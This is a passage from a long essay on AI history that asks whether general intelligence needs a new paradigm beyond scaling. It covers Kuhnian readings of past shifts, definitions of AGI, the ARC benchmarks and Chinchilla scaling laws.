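Olazaran argues that the symbolic camp won because it had stronger allies. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded it generously, and symbolic programs suited the fast-improving digital computers, while Rosenblatt could not raise the money for a large machine. Olazaran also holds that, in general, technical superiority results from winning a scientific controversy and cannot cause the win, but his own evidence counts against this. Widrow told him that his group "tried, and tried, and tried" to train multilayer networks, and gave their failure as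 the reason for leaving the field. Marshall Yovits, who had handled Rosenblatt's funding at the Office of Naval Research, thought a larger machine would have been pointless.

The victory of symbolic AI was probably not a paradigm shift in Kuhn's terms. AI in the 1960s had competing schools, as optics had before Newton, and symbolic AI became the field's first shared paradigm. There was no general crisis either. Haigh's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, in Communications of the ACM, finds that the AI community grew steadily through the 1970s. The next generation of textbooks left out the losing schools, and one from 1983 dismissed learning by random networks in two sentences.

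### Expert systems and their decline

Expert systems came closer to a crisis. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, another of Haigh's columns in Communications of the ACM, describes XCON, a program that worked out how to assemble customers' orders for the computer maker DEC. XCON began with 480 rules. DEC said that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 the company had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and few other companies could afford anything similar. The most ambitious project, Cyc, aimed to write down common sense. Its founder, Doug Lenat, estimated in the 1980s that writing down an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take 2,000 person-years. Cyc now has 30 million rules but has not become the system Lenat imagined.

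In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale warned a conference that inflated expectations could lead to a collapse, which some people were already calling an "AI winter". The collapse came a few years later. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and fell until about 1999.

Common sense was a real anomaly for the rule-based approach, since adding more rules never seemed to be enough. But much of the approach's collapse was commercial, and no successor was ready. Kuhn thought scientists give up one paradigm only by adopting another, whereas AI researchers split up to work on insect-like robots, programs that evolve, and networks of probabilities. Companies also kept using the rules under the name "business logic".

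### Statistical language processing

The history of language processing fits Kuhn better. Researchers had long assumed that a program must know about the world to analyse a sentence. Their stock example was the pair "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". A program seems to need to know that fruit flies exist and time flies don't in order to tell that "flies" is a verb in the first sentence and part of a noun phrase in the second.

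In the 1970s Fred Jelinek's group at IBM tried another method. Their program used a large body of text to estimate how likely one word is to follow another, and used those probabilities to guess which word a speaker had said. Much of the text, some 100 million words, came from legal documents IBM had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe needed all night for each sentence. By about 1992, as Haigh recounts, statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream research.

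The standards for a good solution changed along with the method. Unlike a table of word frequencies, a linguist's rule can explain why a sentence is ambiguous. Jelinek joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. Judea Pearl, whose own probabilistic networks can show the reasoning behind a conclusion, later criticised the data-driven approach as "just fitting a curve to data". So this change had an anomaly, new standards and a loss of explanation. There was little crisis, partly because the new method developed outside the field it took over, at IBM, which did not think of Jelinek's work as AI.

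### Backpropagation and AlexNet

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential paper on backpropagation, a way of training networks with several layers. It replaces the neuron's all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve f, so that a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output. The program can then work backwards from the error. If δₖ measures how strongly the error depends on the total input to neuron k, then for a neuron j in the layer before,

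δⱼ = f′(zⱼ) Σₖ wₖⱼ δₖ

where zⱼ is neuron j's total input, f′ is the slope of the curve at that point, and wₖⱼ is the weight on the connection from j to k. Repeating this layer by layer shows how to adjust every weight in the network. Other researchers had worked on the idea earlier, Olazaran notes, and had met considerable resistance within AI.

Neural networks became respectable again, and in the 1990s banks used them to read cheques, but they stayed marginal until the 2010s, when the ImageNet competition changed people's minds. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. The best error rate in 2011 was 25.8%. In 2012 AlexNet, a deep network by Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, achieved 16.4%, about ten percentage points better than the runner-up. By 2014 nearly every entry used deep learning.

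Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, ask why the 2012 ImageNet result had such an effect, when Jürgen Schmidhuber's team had won four vision contests with deep networks in the previous sixteen months. They point to the size of ImageNet, which had more than a million images, while its best-known predecessor had about 20,000. The larger dataset favoured the method that gained most from data and computing power. The computation behind leading results had doubled about every two years before 2012, and afterwards it doubled every three or four months. Dotan and Milli argue that people who prefer different types of model also disagree about how to compare them, which is a form of Kuhn's incommensurability.

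Dotan and Milli are right that standards shifted, but anyone who already cared about accuracy, as the other entrants did, could see a ten-point gap without new standards. They also observe that a type of model is not a theory. A neural network does not contradict a hand-written vision program the way Einstein's account of time contradicts Newton's, so most of Kuhn's puzzles about meaning don't arise.

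Researchers' careers look more like what Kuhn described. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed more than 5,000 machine-learning scientists and found that those who had been successful adapted more slowly to deep learning. Scientists who stuck to their old topics published more papers, but after 2012 their work had less citation impact. Citations partly follow fashion, so this does not show that the work was worse.

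### Transformers, pretrained models and reasoning

Later changes came faster and caused less conflict. Before 2017, most language networks processed a sentence one word at a time, and researchers had added attention to help them translate. The transformer kept attention but dropped the word-by-word processing, so hardware could process all positions in a text at once during training. Translation systems were still improving when the transformer arrived, and many of the people who had built the older networks adopted it. Pretraining then allowed one model to do tasks that had each needed a separate model. In 2024, companies began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering.

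Pretraining has the best claim of these to be a paradigm shift. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 language researchers, who recognised familiar cycles but saw no precedent for recent changes in benchmarks and software. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (2024) examines how the term "language model" has lasted while its meaning has shifted, which resembles Kuhn's point about "mass". The resemblance is limited, because Jelinek's program and a current chatbot both assign probabilities to the next word.

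### One line since the 1950s

Another view is that none of this amounts to a paradigm shift, because today's models are enormous descendants of Rosenblatt's perceptron, an idea that needed only faster computers and more data. Transformer describes them as "perceptrons all the way down". The 2012 AlexNet paper says its results could be improved "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

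After 1986, progress in neural networks depended largely on better hardware, but before then it also required new ideas. Rosenblatt himself listed the training of multilayer networks among the problems that needed theory, not just larger simulations. Some new ideas still mattered after 1986. Dotan and Milli mention a change to the curve inside each neuron, from an S-shape to one that is zero for negative inputs and a straight line for positive ones. Many researchers consider this change essential to the revival of deep learning, though it takes roughly one line of code.

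Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, allows for both new ideas and continuity. Alexander lists landmarks from the neural networks of the 1950s to the reasoning models of 2024, and uses the time since the transformer appeared to estimate how long another advance of that size will take. He argues that new paradigms have let scaling continue after an old paradigm stopped improving with scale. His argument fits the end of expert systems, since faster computers did not reduce the number of people XCON needed. It fits the transformer less well, because the older networks had not stopped improving.

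### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton drew the best-known lesson from this history. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods that make use of computation have always beaten methods that build in human knowledge, and by a large margin.

Sutton gives four main examples. Most computer-chess researchers tried to capture how people understand the game, but in 1997 a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The same happened in Go twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Deep learning made obsolete the programs that vision researchers had written to look for edges and simple solid shapes.

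Sutton attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Computing power hardly changes during one research project, so the quickest way to improve a program is to add what the researchers know. That works for a while and is satisfying. Over a longer period, computing power grows enormously, and search and learning methods benefit. Programs full of human knowledge tend to be too complicated to take advantage of that growth.

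The history is more complicated than the essay suggests. The networks that won in vision use convolution, running the same small pattern detector over every part of an image. Their designers built in the knowledge that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left, a design choice Sutton mentions only in passing. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week, in *A Better Lesson*, that the essay matched a way of thinking common among newcomers to AI, who would rather add computing power than design a specialised structure. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for the lesson to apply. Sutton's four examples all have a clear score, such as a game won or a word transcribed correctly, but much human work does not.

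Both sides of the present dispute cite Sutton's essay. Defenders of scaling see the transformer as the kind of general method he recommends, since nobody writes grammar or physics into it. Critics point to the ending, where he says we want agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". A model trained on human text contains much of what people have discovered. Sutton sides with the critics and calls language models a dead end.

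His argument counts against relying on pretraining alone. The supply of human-written text is limited, so a method that depends on it cannot keep making use of more computation indefinitely. The argument counts much less against reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where more computation allows more attempts. Since the current approach includes both, the essay supports neither side as clearly as its readers tend to think.

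### What the earlier changes can show

For the dispute about scaling, it matters whether the old approach had stopped improving before each change, whether the new idea already existed, and how long that idea took to become dominant. Expert systems don't have their own row in the table below because no single approach replaced them.

| Change | Had the old approach stalled? | Did the new idea already exist? | Rough time from idea to dominance |
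|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons to symbolic AI, 1960s | Yes, for lack of a way to train several layers | Yes, since the 1950s | 10 years |
| Hand-written rules to statistics in language processing, about 1992 | Largely | Yes, at IBM since the 1970s | 20 years |
| Hand-designed features to deep networks in vision, 2012 | Unclear | Yes, since 1986 or earlier | 26 years or more |
| Word-by-word networks to transformers, from 2017 | No | Partly: attention dates from 2014 | A few years |
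| Single-task models to pretrained models, about 2018–2020 | No | Yes, on a smaller scale | A few years |
| Immediate answers to long reasoning, from 2024 | Disputed | Yes, since about 2022 | 2 to 3 years |

Vision is unclear because the runner-up in 2012 did no better than the winner in 2011, and one flat year is not a plateau.

In every case, at least part of the new idea already existed, often with few supporters, so if scaling fails, its replacement may be something a small group is working on now. The old approach didn't always stall first, so continued progress by today's models doesn't rule out a better design. New ideas took decades to replace old ones when computers were too slow for them or their supporters were outsiders, but a few years once large companies could try them at scale. The shorter times are probably the better guide to the present, although they come from smaller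 changes.

None of these changes gave AI a theory like Newton's, which explained the planetary motions Kepler had described. AI researchers have instead mostly given up explanations in return for performance. Dhar notes that deep learning is far better than earlier paradigms at perception but worse at explanation and transparency. Another such shift could produce human-like AI without anyone learning how intelligence works.

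Six cases are very few, and they aren't independent. Cheaper computation helped bring about most of them, and some of the same people were involved in more than one. Hinton worked on both backpropagation and AlexNet, and Sutskever went from AlexNet to co-founding OpenAI. The list also leaves out ideas that had supporters but never became dominant. In a 1996 textbook that Haigh cites, the philosopher Andy Clark named three main approaches to AI: symbolic AI, neural networks and artificial life, which included evolving programs and insect-like robots. Neural networks took over and artificial life faded, but a reader in 1996 could not have predicted this from the field's history.

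## What would count as general or human-like intelligence

The first premise of the new-paradigm claim is that general or human-like intelligence requires some ability C. Whether this is true depends on how those terms are defined, and people who argue about scaling define them in several ways. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Much of the argument that followed was about the definition.

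### Doing many things well

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They measured the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

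Nobody can calculate this number, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. The number also depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that any agent a computer can run, however inept, scores close to the maximum in some language. The formula counts only results, so an agent needs ability C only if lacking it lowers its reward. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, treats human-level AGI as one point on a continuum that ends in a theoretically ideal agent.

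Economic definitions are also based only on results. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. An expert interviewed for Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree* asks why economic value should set the threshold. A threshold based on economic value changes with the economy. Most American workers farmed in 1800, so a fleet of self-driving tractors and harvesters might have come close to meeting this definition.

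OpenAI has a test of professional tasks, GDPval, but published no result for Astra (EconoTimes, 2026). The research group Epoch AI tested six models, including Astra's successor, on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch is only one small employer, but its test provides the kind of evidence an economic definition requires.

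### Learning new things efficiently

François Chollet's objection to all such measures is that developers can buy skill. Given enough rules or training data, they can make a program excellent at chess without it being any good at learning something else. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His full formula is long, but its core is an average over many tasks of

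difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

If two students start with the same knowledge and pass the same exam, one after ten lessons and the other after a thousand, the first has shown more intelligence in Chollet's sense. To compare machines with people, Chollet wanted tests that assume only what small children know, such as that objects persist and can collide.

The numerator and denominator are both hard to measure. AI companies rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much relevant experience a model has had.

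### Matching a human profile

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that at least matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of human test results. Each of ten abilities, including mathematics, reasoning, working memory and vision, counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

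A total like this can mislead, because a model that scored 90% but had no long-term memory would forget each day's work and be much less useful than 90% of an employee. The choice of abilities is also a problem. Psychologists identified them by studying how people's scores vary together, and this method can miss skills that almost every adult has, such as picking up a cup without spilling it, because people hardly differ in them. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills because they want to assess the mind and not the body, but Yann LeCun thinks machines are furthest behind people in physical tasks.

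### Is human intelligence general?

LeCun dislikes the word "general" because he considers human intelligence highly specialised. In an exchange with Demis Hassabis on X in December 2025, he calculated that brains can implement only a vanishingly small share of the possible rules for turning visual inputs into yes-or-no answers. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each carries one bit, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules. Describing all the connections in a brain takes perhaps 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so brains can implement at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) of these rules.

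Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that people can't do everything, but given enough time and memory they can in principle learn anything a computer can compute. Hassabis has the stronger argument on this point, because almost all the rules in LeCun's count are random noise that no one would want to learn. The calculation shows that no physical system is universal, but it doesn't show that human intelligence is narrow.

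LeCun's case against language models still stands, because it doesn't depend on generality. His version of premise 1 is about *human-like* intelligence, by which he means that machines should be good at what people are specialised in. A model could have a wider range of abilities than any person and still lack human-like intelligence in this sense.

### Results and mechanism

"Human-like" is ambiguous too. It can mean that a machine achieves what people achieve, or that it works the way people do. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length and answers by looking up the next line. Block thought this machine would have the intelligence of a toaster, even though it would converse perfectly.

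Block's example shows that good results do not logically guarantee intelligence. But it is a poor guide to real machines, because there are far too many possible conversations for anything to store. A system that keeps solving new problems must have some shorter way of representing them, so its results on those problems are some evidence of how it works.

In ARC Prize's test games, Astra wrote the rules as compact logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. Marcus (2026), who had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He added that the key question, how robust the ability is, was still open. Astra's notes look a lot like a careful person's, but they don't show whether the processes that produced them resemble human thought.

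In judging whether human-like AI needs a new paradigm, a system's results matter more than how it works. If "human-like" means "works like a brain", a transformer could fail to qualify whatever it achieved, and we could establish that without testing the next model.

### Three hard cases

The definitions lead to different conclusions about a model that proves famous theorems but can't clear a table, a person who can't do mathematics, and a system that needs a million times more practice than a person but ends up performing better.

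| Definition | Proves theorems, can't clear a table | Person who can't do mathematics | A million times the practice, better in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Gains on one, loses on the other | Slightly lower score | High score, if the practice came before the test |
| OpenAI's charter | Depends on whether physical work counts | Fails, as any individual would | Passes, if it covers most work |
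| Chollet | Depends on how fast it could learn to clear tables | Can score well by learning other things quickly | Scores badly |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Can pass | At most 90% | Can pass |
| LeCun | Not human-like | Human-like | Probably not human-like |

Something like the first case occurred in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol, which could tackle research problems in mathematics, scored 7.8% on ARC Prize's games, most of which people finish in minutes. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called the score scandalously bad but also scandalously good, since GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43%. The test set-up caused part of the failure. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official software discarded the model's reasoning after every move, and that OpenAI got 38.3% from the same model by keeping the reasoning and summarising older material.

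The best argument that critics ask too much of machines is that people who can't do mathematics still count as generally intelligent. A 2026 comment in *Nature*, which Tree of Woe quotes in *Well, That Happened Fast*, assumes that people have general intelligence and concludes that AI already has it too. No individual has every ability that critics require of AI. But people who can't do mathematics can usually remember last week and find their way around an unfamiliar kitchen. A model may lack abilities that nearly everyone has, and it isn't obvious that the gaps in individual people's abilities excuse this.

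OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 comes close to the third case. It played the equivalent of 45,000 years of games against itself, and in 2019 it beat the world champions in a version with a restricted choice of characters. Such slow learning matters little to a company that can train a system once and copy it a million times, but it is a serious problem if the system has to learn a new employee's job in a week.

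### The ARC tests

Chollet turned his definition into a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it exactly to a new grid. In one public puzzle, the first grid has green lines on black, and the second is the same except that every black area enclosed by green has turned yellow. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

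Language models did very badly on the test at first. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, despite an enormous increase in scale, scored only 5% in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which it had trained to reason at length, scored 75.7% within the test's $10,000 computing limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" in an announcement that the software developer Willison (2024) reproduces. A person would do a puzzle for about $5, whereas ARC Prize initially estimated o3's cost per puzzle at about $20 for the smaller run, which implies about $3,400 for the larger one. It later raised its estimate for the larger run to perhaps $30,000 a puzzle.

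Chollet still said that o3 was not AGI, because it failed some very easy puzzles. By 2025, The Decoder reports, he was arguing that bigger models alone had stopped bringing progress and that the important change was "test-time adaptation", in which a system adjusts itself to each problem. The term covers two methods. Some contest entrants changed a small model's weights for each puzzle, and reached 53.5% on the benchmark's first version in 2024. Models like o3 keep their weights fixed and write out longer reasoning. Changing the weights for each puzzle departs from the current approach, but longer reasoning, which prevailed, is part of it. So Chollet was right about pretraining, but that gives little support to the claim that AI needs a new paradigm.

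ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grid but combines several rules. People need about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for the earlier version. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that at least two people solved each puzzle, but the average person scored 60%. The public version of OpenAI's o3 scored about 3%.

In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the player gets no instructions and must discover both the rules and the aim of a small game. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), if a strong human player finishes a level in h moves and the model takes a, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, with a cap. A model that takes 100 moves where the person took 10 scores 1%. Critics in eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* said this method would produce low scores. They had a point, because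 a model that finished every level in three times the human number of moves would score only 11%. The often-repeated statement that humans can solve every game means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

By late November 2026, ARC Prize's results looked like this:

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best early result | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | About 3% (o3, April 2025) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) |
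| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

The third column probably mixes set-ups, since the list uses GPT-5.6's score with the standard harness but GPT-6's with the more generous one. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives like-for-like scores of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small shows that a model can do well on the grids and still do very badly at the games.

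High scores measure Chollet's kind of intelligence only if the puzzles are new to the model. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives reason to doubt that the puzzles in the first two versions of the test were new. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the test's private number-to-colour code, which the prompt had not mentioned. Companies could also generate millions of similar puzzles and train on those.

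The games show signs of the same thing. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, nearly four times the previous record, but gained much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On one Witness game that combined rules in an unusual way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Ning thinks this is consistent with Anthropic having trained the model on similar games, although no one outside the company knows what training data it used.

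### Moving the goalposts

Supporters of scaling complain that whenever a machine passes a test of intelligence, critics decide that the test didn't require intelligence after all. Chess is the classic example. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. But the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 could only play chess, and Hofstadter had rightly changed his mind by then.

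The critics reply that each test was only a stand-in for something harder to measure. That is fair if they said so before a machine passed. Lukas Donkers, who designed games for ARC-AGI-3, did so while models were still failing it. He said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that a perfect score would not mean AGI had arrived, but that it had not arrived as long as the test was unsolved. Chollet likewise said in advance only that fast gains would be real progress towards AGI, not that they would be AGI, though the headline of Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* went further.

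ARC Prize was less careful about what passing its test would require. In late 2025, when ARC-AGI-2 was its main unbeaten test, ARC Prize announced on its website, "AGI remains unsolved. New ideas still needed." Within a year, general-purpose models from three companies had scored over 90% on it. Passing ARC-AGI-2 therefore did not require new ideas of the kind ARC Prize suggested, unless those companies made conceptual advances and kept them secret.

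Chollet has also given a rule for when to stop making new tests. In December 2024 he wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The first version of his test lasted about five years before a model passed 85%, the second at most fifteen months, and the third less than six months. Such tasks are therefore getting harder to find on a screen, though they are still common in physical settings such as a kitchen.

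### Which versions of the claim can fail

Economic definitions make the new-paradigm claim testable, but only slowly, because someone has to specify which jobs count and how good the work must be, and then test the models on those jobs. The profile in *A Definition of AGI* is quicker to apply. Long-term memory is its obvious candidate for C, and a critic can predict that no scaled-up model will score well on it.

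A model might keep good notes and look things up in them, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard such workarounds as covering up a missing ability. If a critic goes further and insists that real memory means changed weights, the third premise becomes true by definition, because the current approach uses models with fixed weights. No experiment could then count against the premise, but it would no longer be a claim about what the models can do.

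Chollet's definition has a similar weak point in the word "experience". The best models are already more efficient than most people if experience includes only moves in a new game, but they could never catch up if it also includes every token of pretraining. The definition also doesn't settle whether human evolution should count as pretraining, which is a question about how people learn.

Some arguments also start from requirements that scaling has little chance of meeting. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) lists 23 constraints drawn from computing, anthropology, law and economics, and argues that none reduces to another. Bakshi infers that no single change of architecture, and no amount of scaling alone, can produce AGI. This doesn't follow, because one advance might satisfy several constraints from different sciences even if none reduces to another. For example, economics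 doesn't reduce to meteorology, yet one drought can change both the weather records and the price of bread. Bakshi does offer five predictions with conditions that would refute them, which is more than most such lists provide.

Many critics use a looser requirement. Francesca Rossi of IBM says that models must "truly understand, not just predict" (Brodsky, in *Beyond big models*). Researchers can test for understanding if it would show up as fewer contradictions or better answers to unfamiliar problems. But if a model could pass such tests and still not understand, critics are using the word in place of evidence.

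LeCun's version is among the easiest to test, because the test doesn't depend on what anyone means by general intelligence. He is wrong if someone scales the current approach and builds a robot that can clear the table in a kitchen it has never seen, after about as much instruction as a new cleaner would need.

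## What scaling has delivered and what scaling laws predict

Critics who say scaling will never supply some ability and defenders who say it will are both making forecasts, and both have a record to draw on. Since 2020, researchers have measured how much language models improve with size, data and computation, and on some measures the improvement has been surprisingly regular.

### Two scaling hypotheses

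The phrase "scaling hypothesis" covers two claims. The strong hypothesis is that more parameters, data and computation are enough for general intelligence. The weak hypothesis is that they are enough when combined with ordinary improvements, such as cleaner data or a more efficient form of attention.

Dario Amodei comes close to the strong hypothesis, but his 2017 list of what matters includes a training objective that keeps working at larger scale, and someone has to find that objective. Nando de Freitas belongs with the weak hypothesis. He declared the game over, but in the same message he called for smarter memory and innovative data. Demis Hassabis has said that scaling might be enough by itself, but he suspects that AGI needs one or two more breakthroughs as large as the transformer. If AGI does need them, both hypotheses are false.

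The record so far fits the weak hypothesis better than the strong one. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold each year over the last decade. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by about a factor of three each year, mostly through many small improvements. Ordinary research has therefore contributed almost as much as bigger training runs.

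### A formula for prediction error

Scaling laws are fitted curves. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted the average prediction error L, in the −log p units of pretraining, to

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, since nobody can be sure how "My favourite colour is" will continue. The other two terms are the reducible error. One shrinks as the model grows and the other as the data grows. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

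Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that companies were making models too large and training them on too little text. To check, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times larger and trained with the same amount of computation.

For Chinchilla, the model-size term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, so the reducible error is 0.247 and the total error is about 1.94. If model size and data both increase tenfold, the terms fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the reducible error falls to 0.124. Training takes roughly 6ND operations, so this requires about 100 times the computation. A hundredfold increase in computation therefore halves the reducible error but lowers the total error by only 6%.

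Perplexity, which is e raised to the power L, is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty. The hundredfold step lowers it from 6.9 to 6.1, and no amount of scaling could lower it below 5.4.

The original constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points by reading positions and colours off a published chart. Their fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.35, B = 2,085 and β = 0.37. One of the original researchers confirmed that DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had also made the published fit worse. With the new constants, the same hundredfold step leaves 44% of the reducible error instead of 50%.

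The correction also removed an inconsistency. The old constants implied that a model should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla was trained on 20. The new constants imply about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later checked the result and explains why the best ratio hardly changes with the compute budget. The ratio grows as compute to the power (α − β)/(α + β), which is close to zero because α and β are nearly equal.

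The formula describes past models better than it predicts much larger ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that it fits the whole DeepMind dataset well, but that when researchers fit it only to low-compute training runs, its predictions for high-compute runs get worse as the gap in compute grows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that such regularities have held across six orders of magnitude of model size but may still break down beyond current experience. The exponents resemble Kepler's third law before Newton in that nobody can derive them from deeper principles.

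### From prediction error to abilities

A low prediction error is not the same as intelligence, and no value of L marks human-level intelligence. In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, asked people to guess the next token of web text and found that even fairly small language models did better. Models passed people on this measure years before they could do most of what people do.

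It is also hard to predict from L which abilities will appear. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, on which models scored near zero over a wide range of sizes and then suddenly improved. They called these abilities emergent, meaning that nobody could have predicted the improvement by extending the curve for smaller models.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied in 2023 that the jump often comes from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer has five tokens and earns credit only if all five are right. A model that gets each token right with probability p scores p⁵. As p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the score goes from 3% to 33% to 77%. If each correct token earns credit, the jump disappears. On one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two metrics,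 neither of which gave partial credit.

That accounts for many of the curves, though the jump still matters, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. The explanation doesn't cover every curve, however. In 2024 a group at Tsinghua University found tests on which models did no better than chance until their pretraining error fell below a certain threshold, even when the metric gave partial credit.

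Researchers can predict some abilities if they are careful. Before finishing GPT-4, OpenAI forecast its success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the computation or less. So a low score from today's models is weak evidence that scaling won't produce an ability. A critic would have a much stronger case if a fine-grained measure of the ability stayed flat while computation grew a thousandfold.

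### GPT-4.5 and the "age of research"

In late 2024 news organisations reported that the next generation of large models was improving less than the companies had hoped. Earlier predictions that progress would stall had been wrong, but now some of the doubts came from inside the industry. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had early access, estimated that its pretraining used about ten times as much computation as GPT-4's. Users found its answers somewhat better informed and better written than its predecessor's, but it cost many times as much, and within months OpenAI withdrew it from its service for developers.

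According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, GPT-4.5's technical gains were consistent with scaling laws. This is plausible, since in the Hoffmann formula ten times the computation removes a little under 30% of the reducible error, and customers were never guaranteed to pay for that improvement. GPT-4.5 is evidence that pretraining alone had become a poor way to spend money, but not that the scaling laws had stopped holding.

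Ilya Sutskever made the "age of research" remark in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. His reason, as Transformer quotes it, was that "now the scale is so big". He granted in the same interview that a hundred times more scale would make a difference, but did not believe it would transform everything. The formula supports his view for pretraining error alone, because that increase would halve the remaining reducible error, which is a real improvement but hardly a transformation.

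In the same month Google released Gemini 3. Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind, who had worked on the Hoffmann formula, said that the improvement over Gemini 2.5 was as large as any the team had seen. He gave much of the credit to better pretraining and said there were "no walls in sight", though he gave no numbers and was promoting a product. In November 2026 OpenAI went further and shared how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reports that OpenAI asked other companies to do the same and proposed using the measure to pace AI development. OpenAI would be unlikely to propose this if it thought pretraining had stopped improving.

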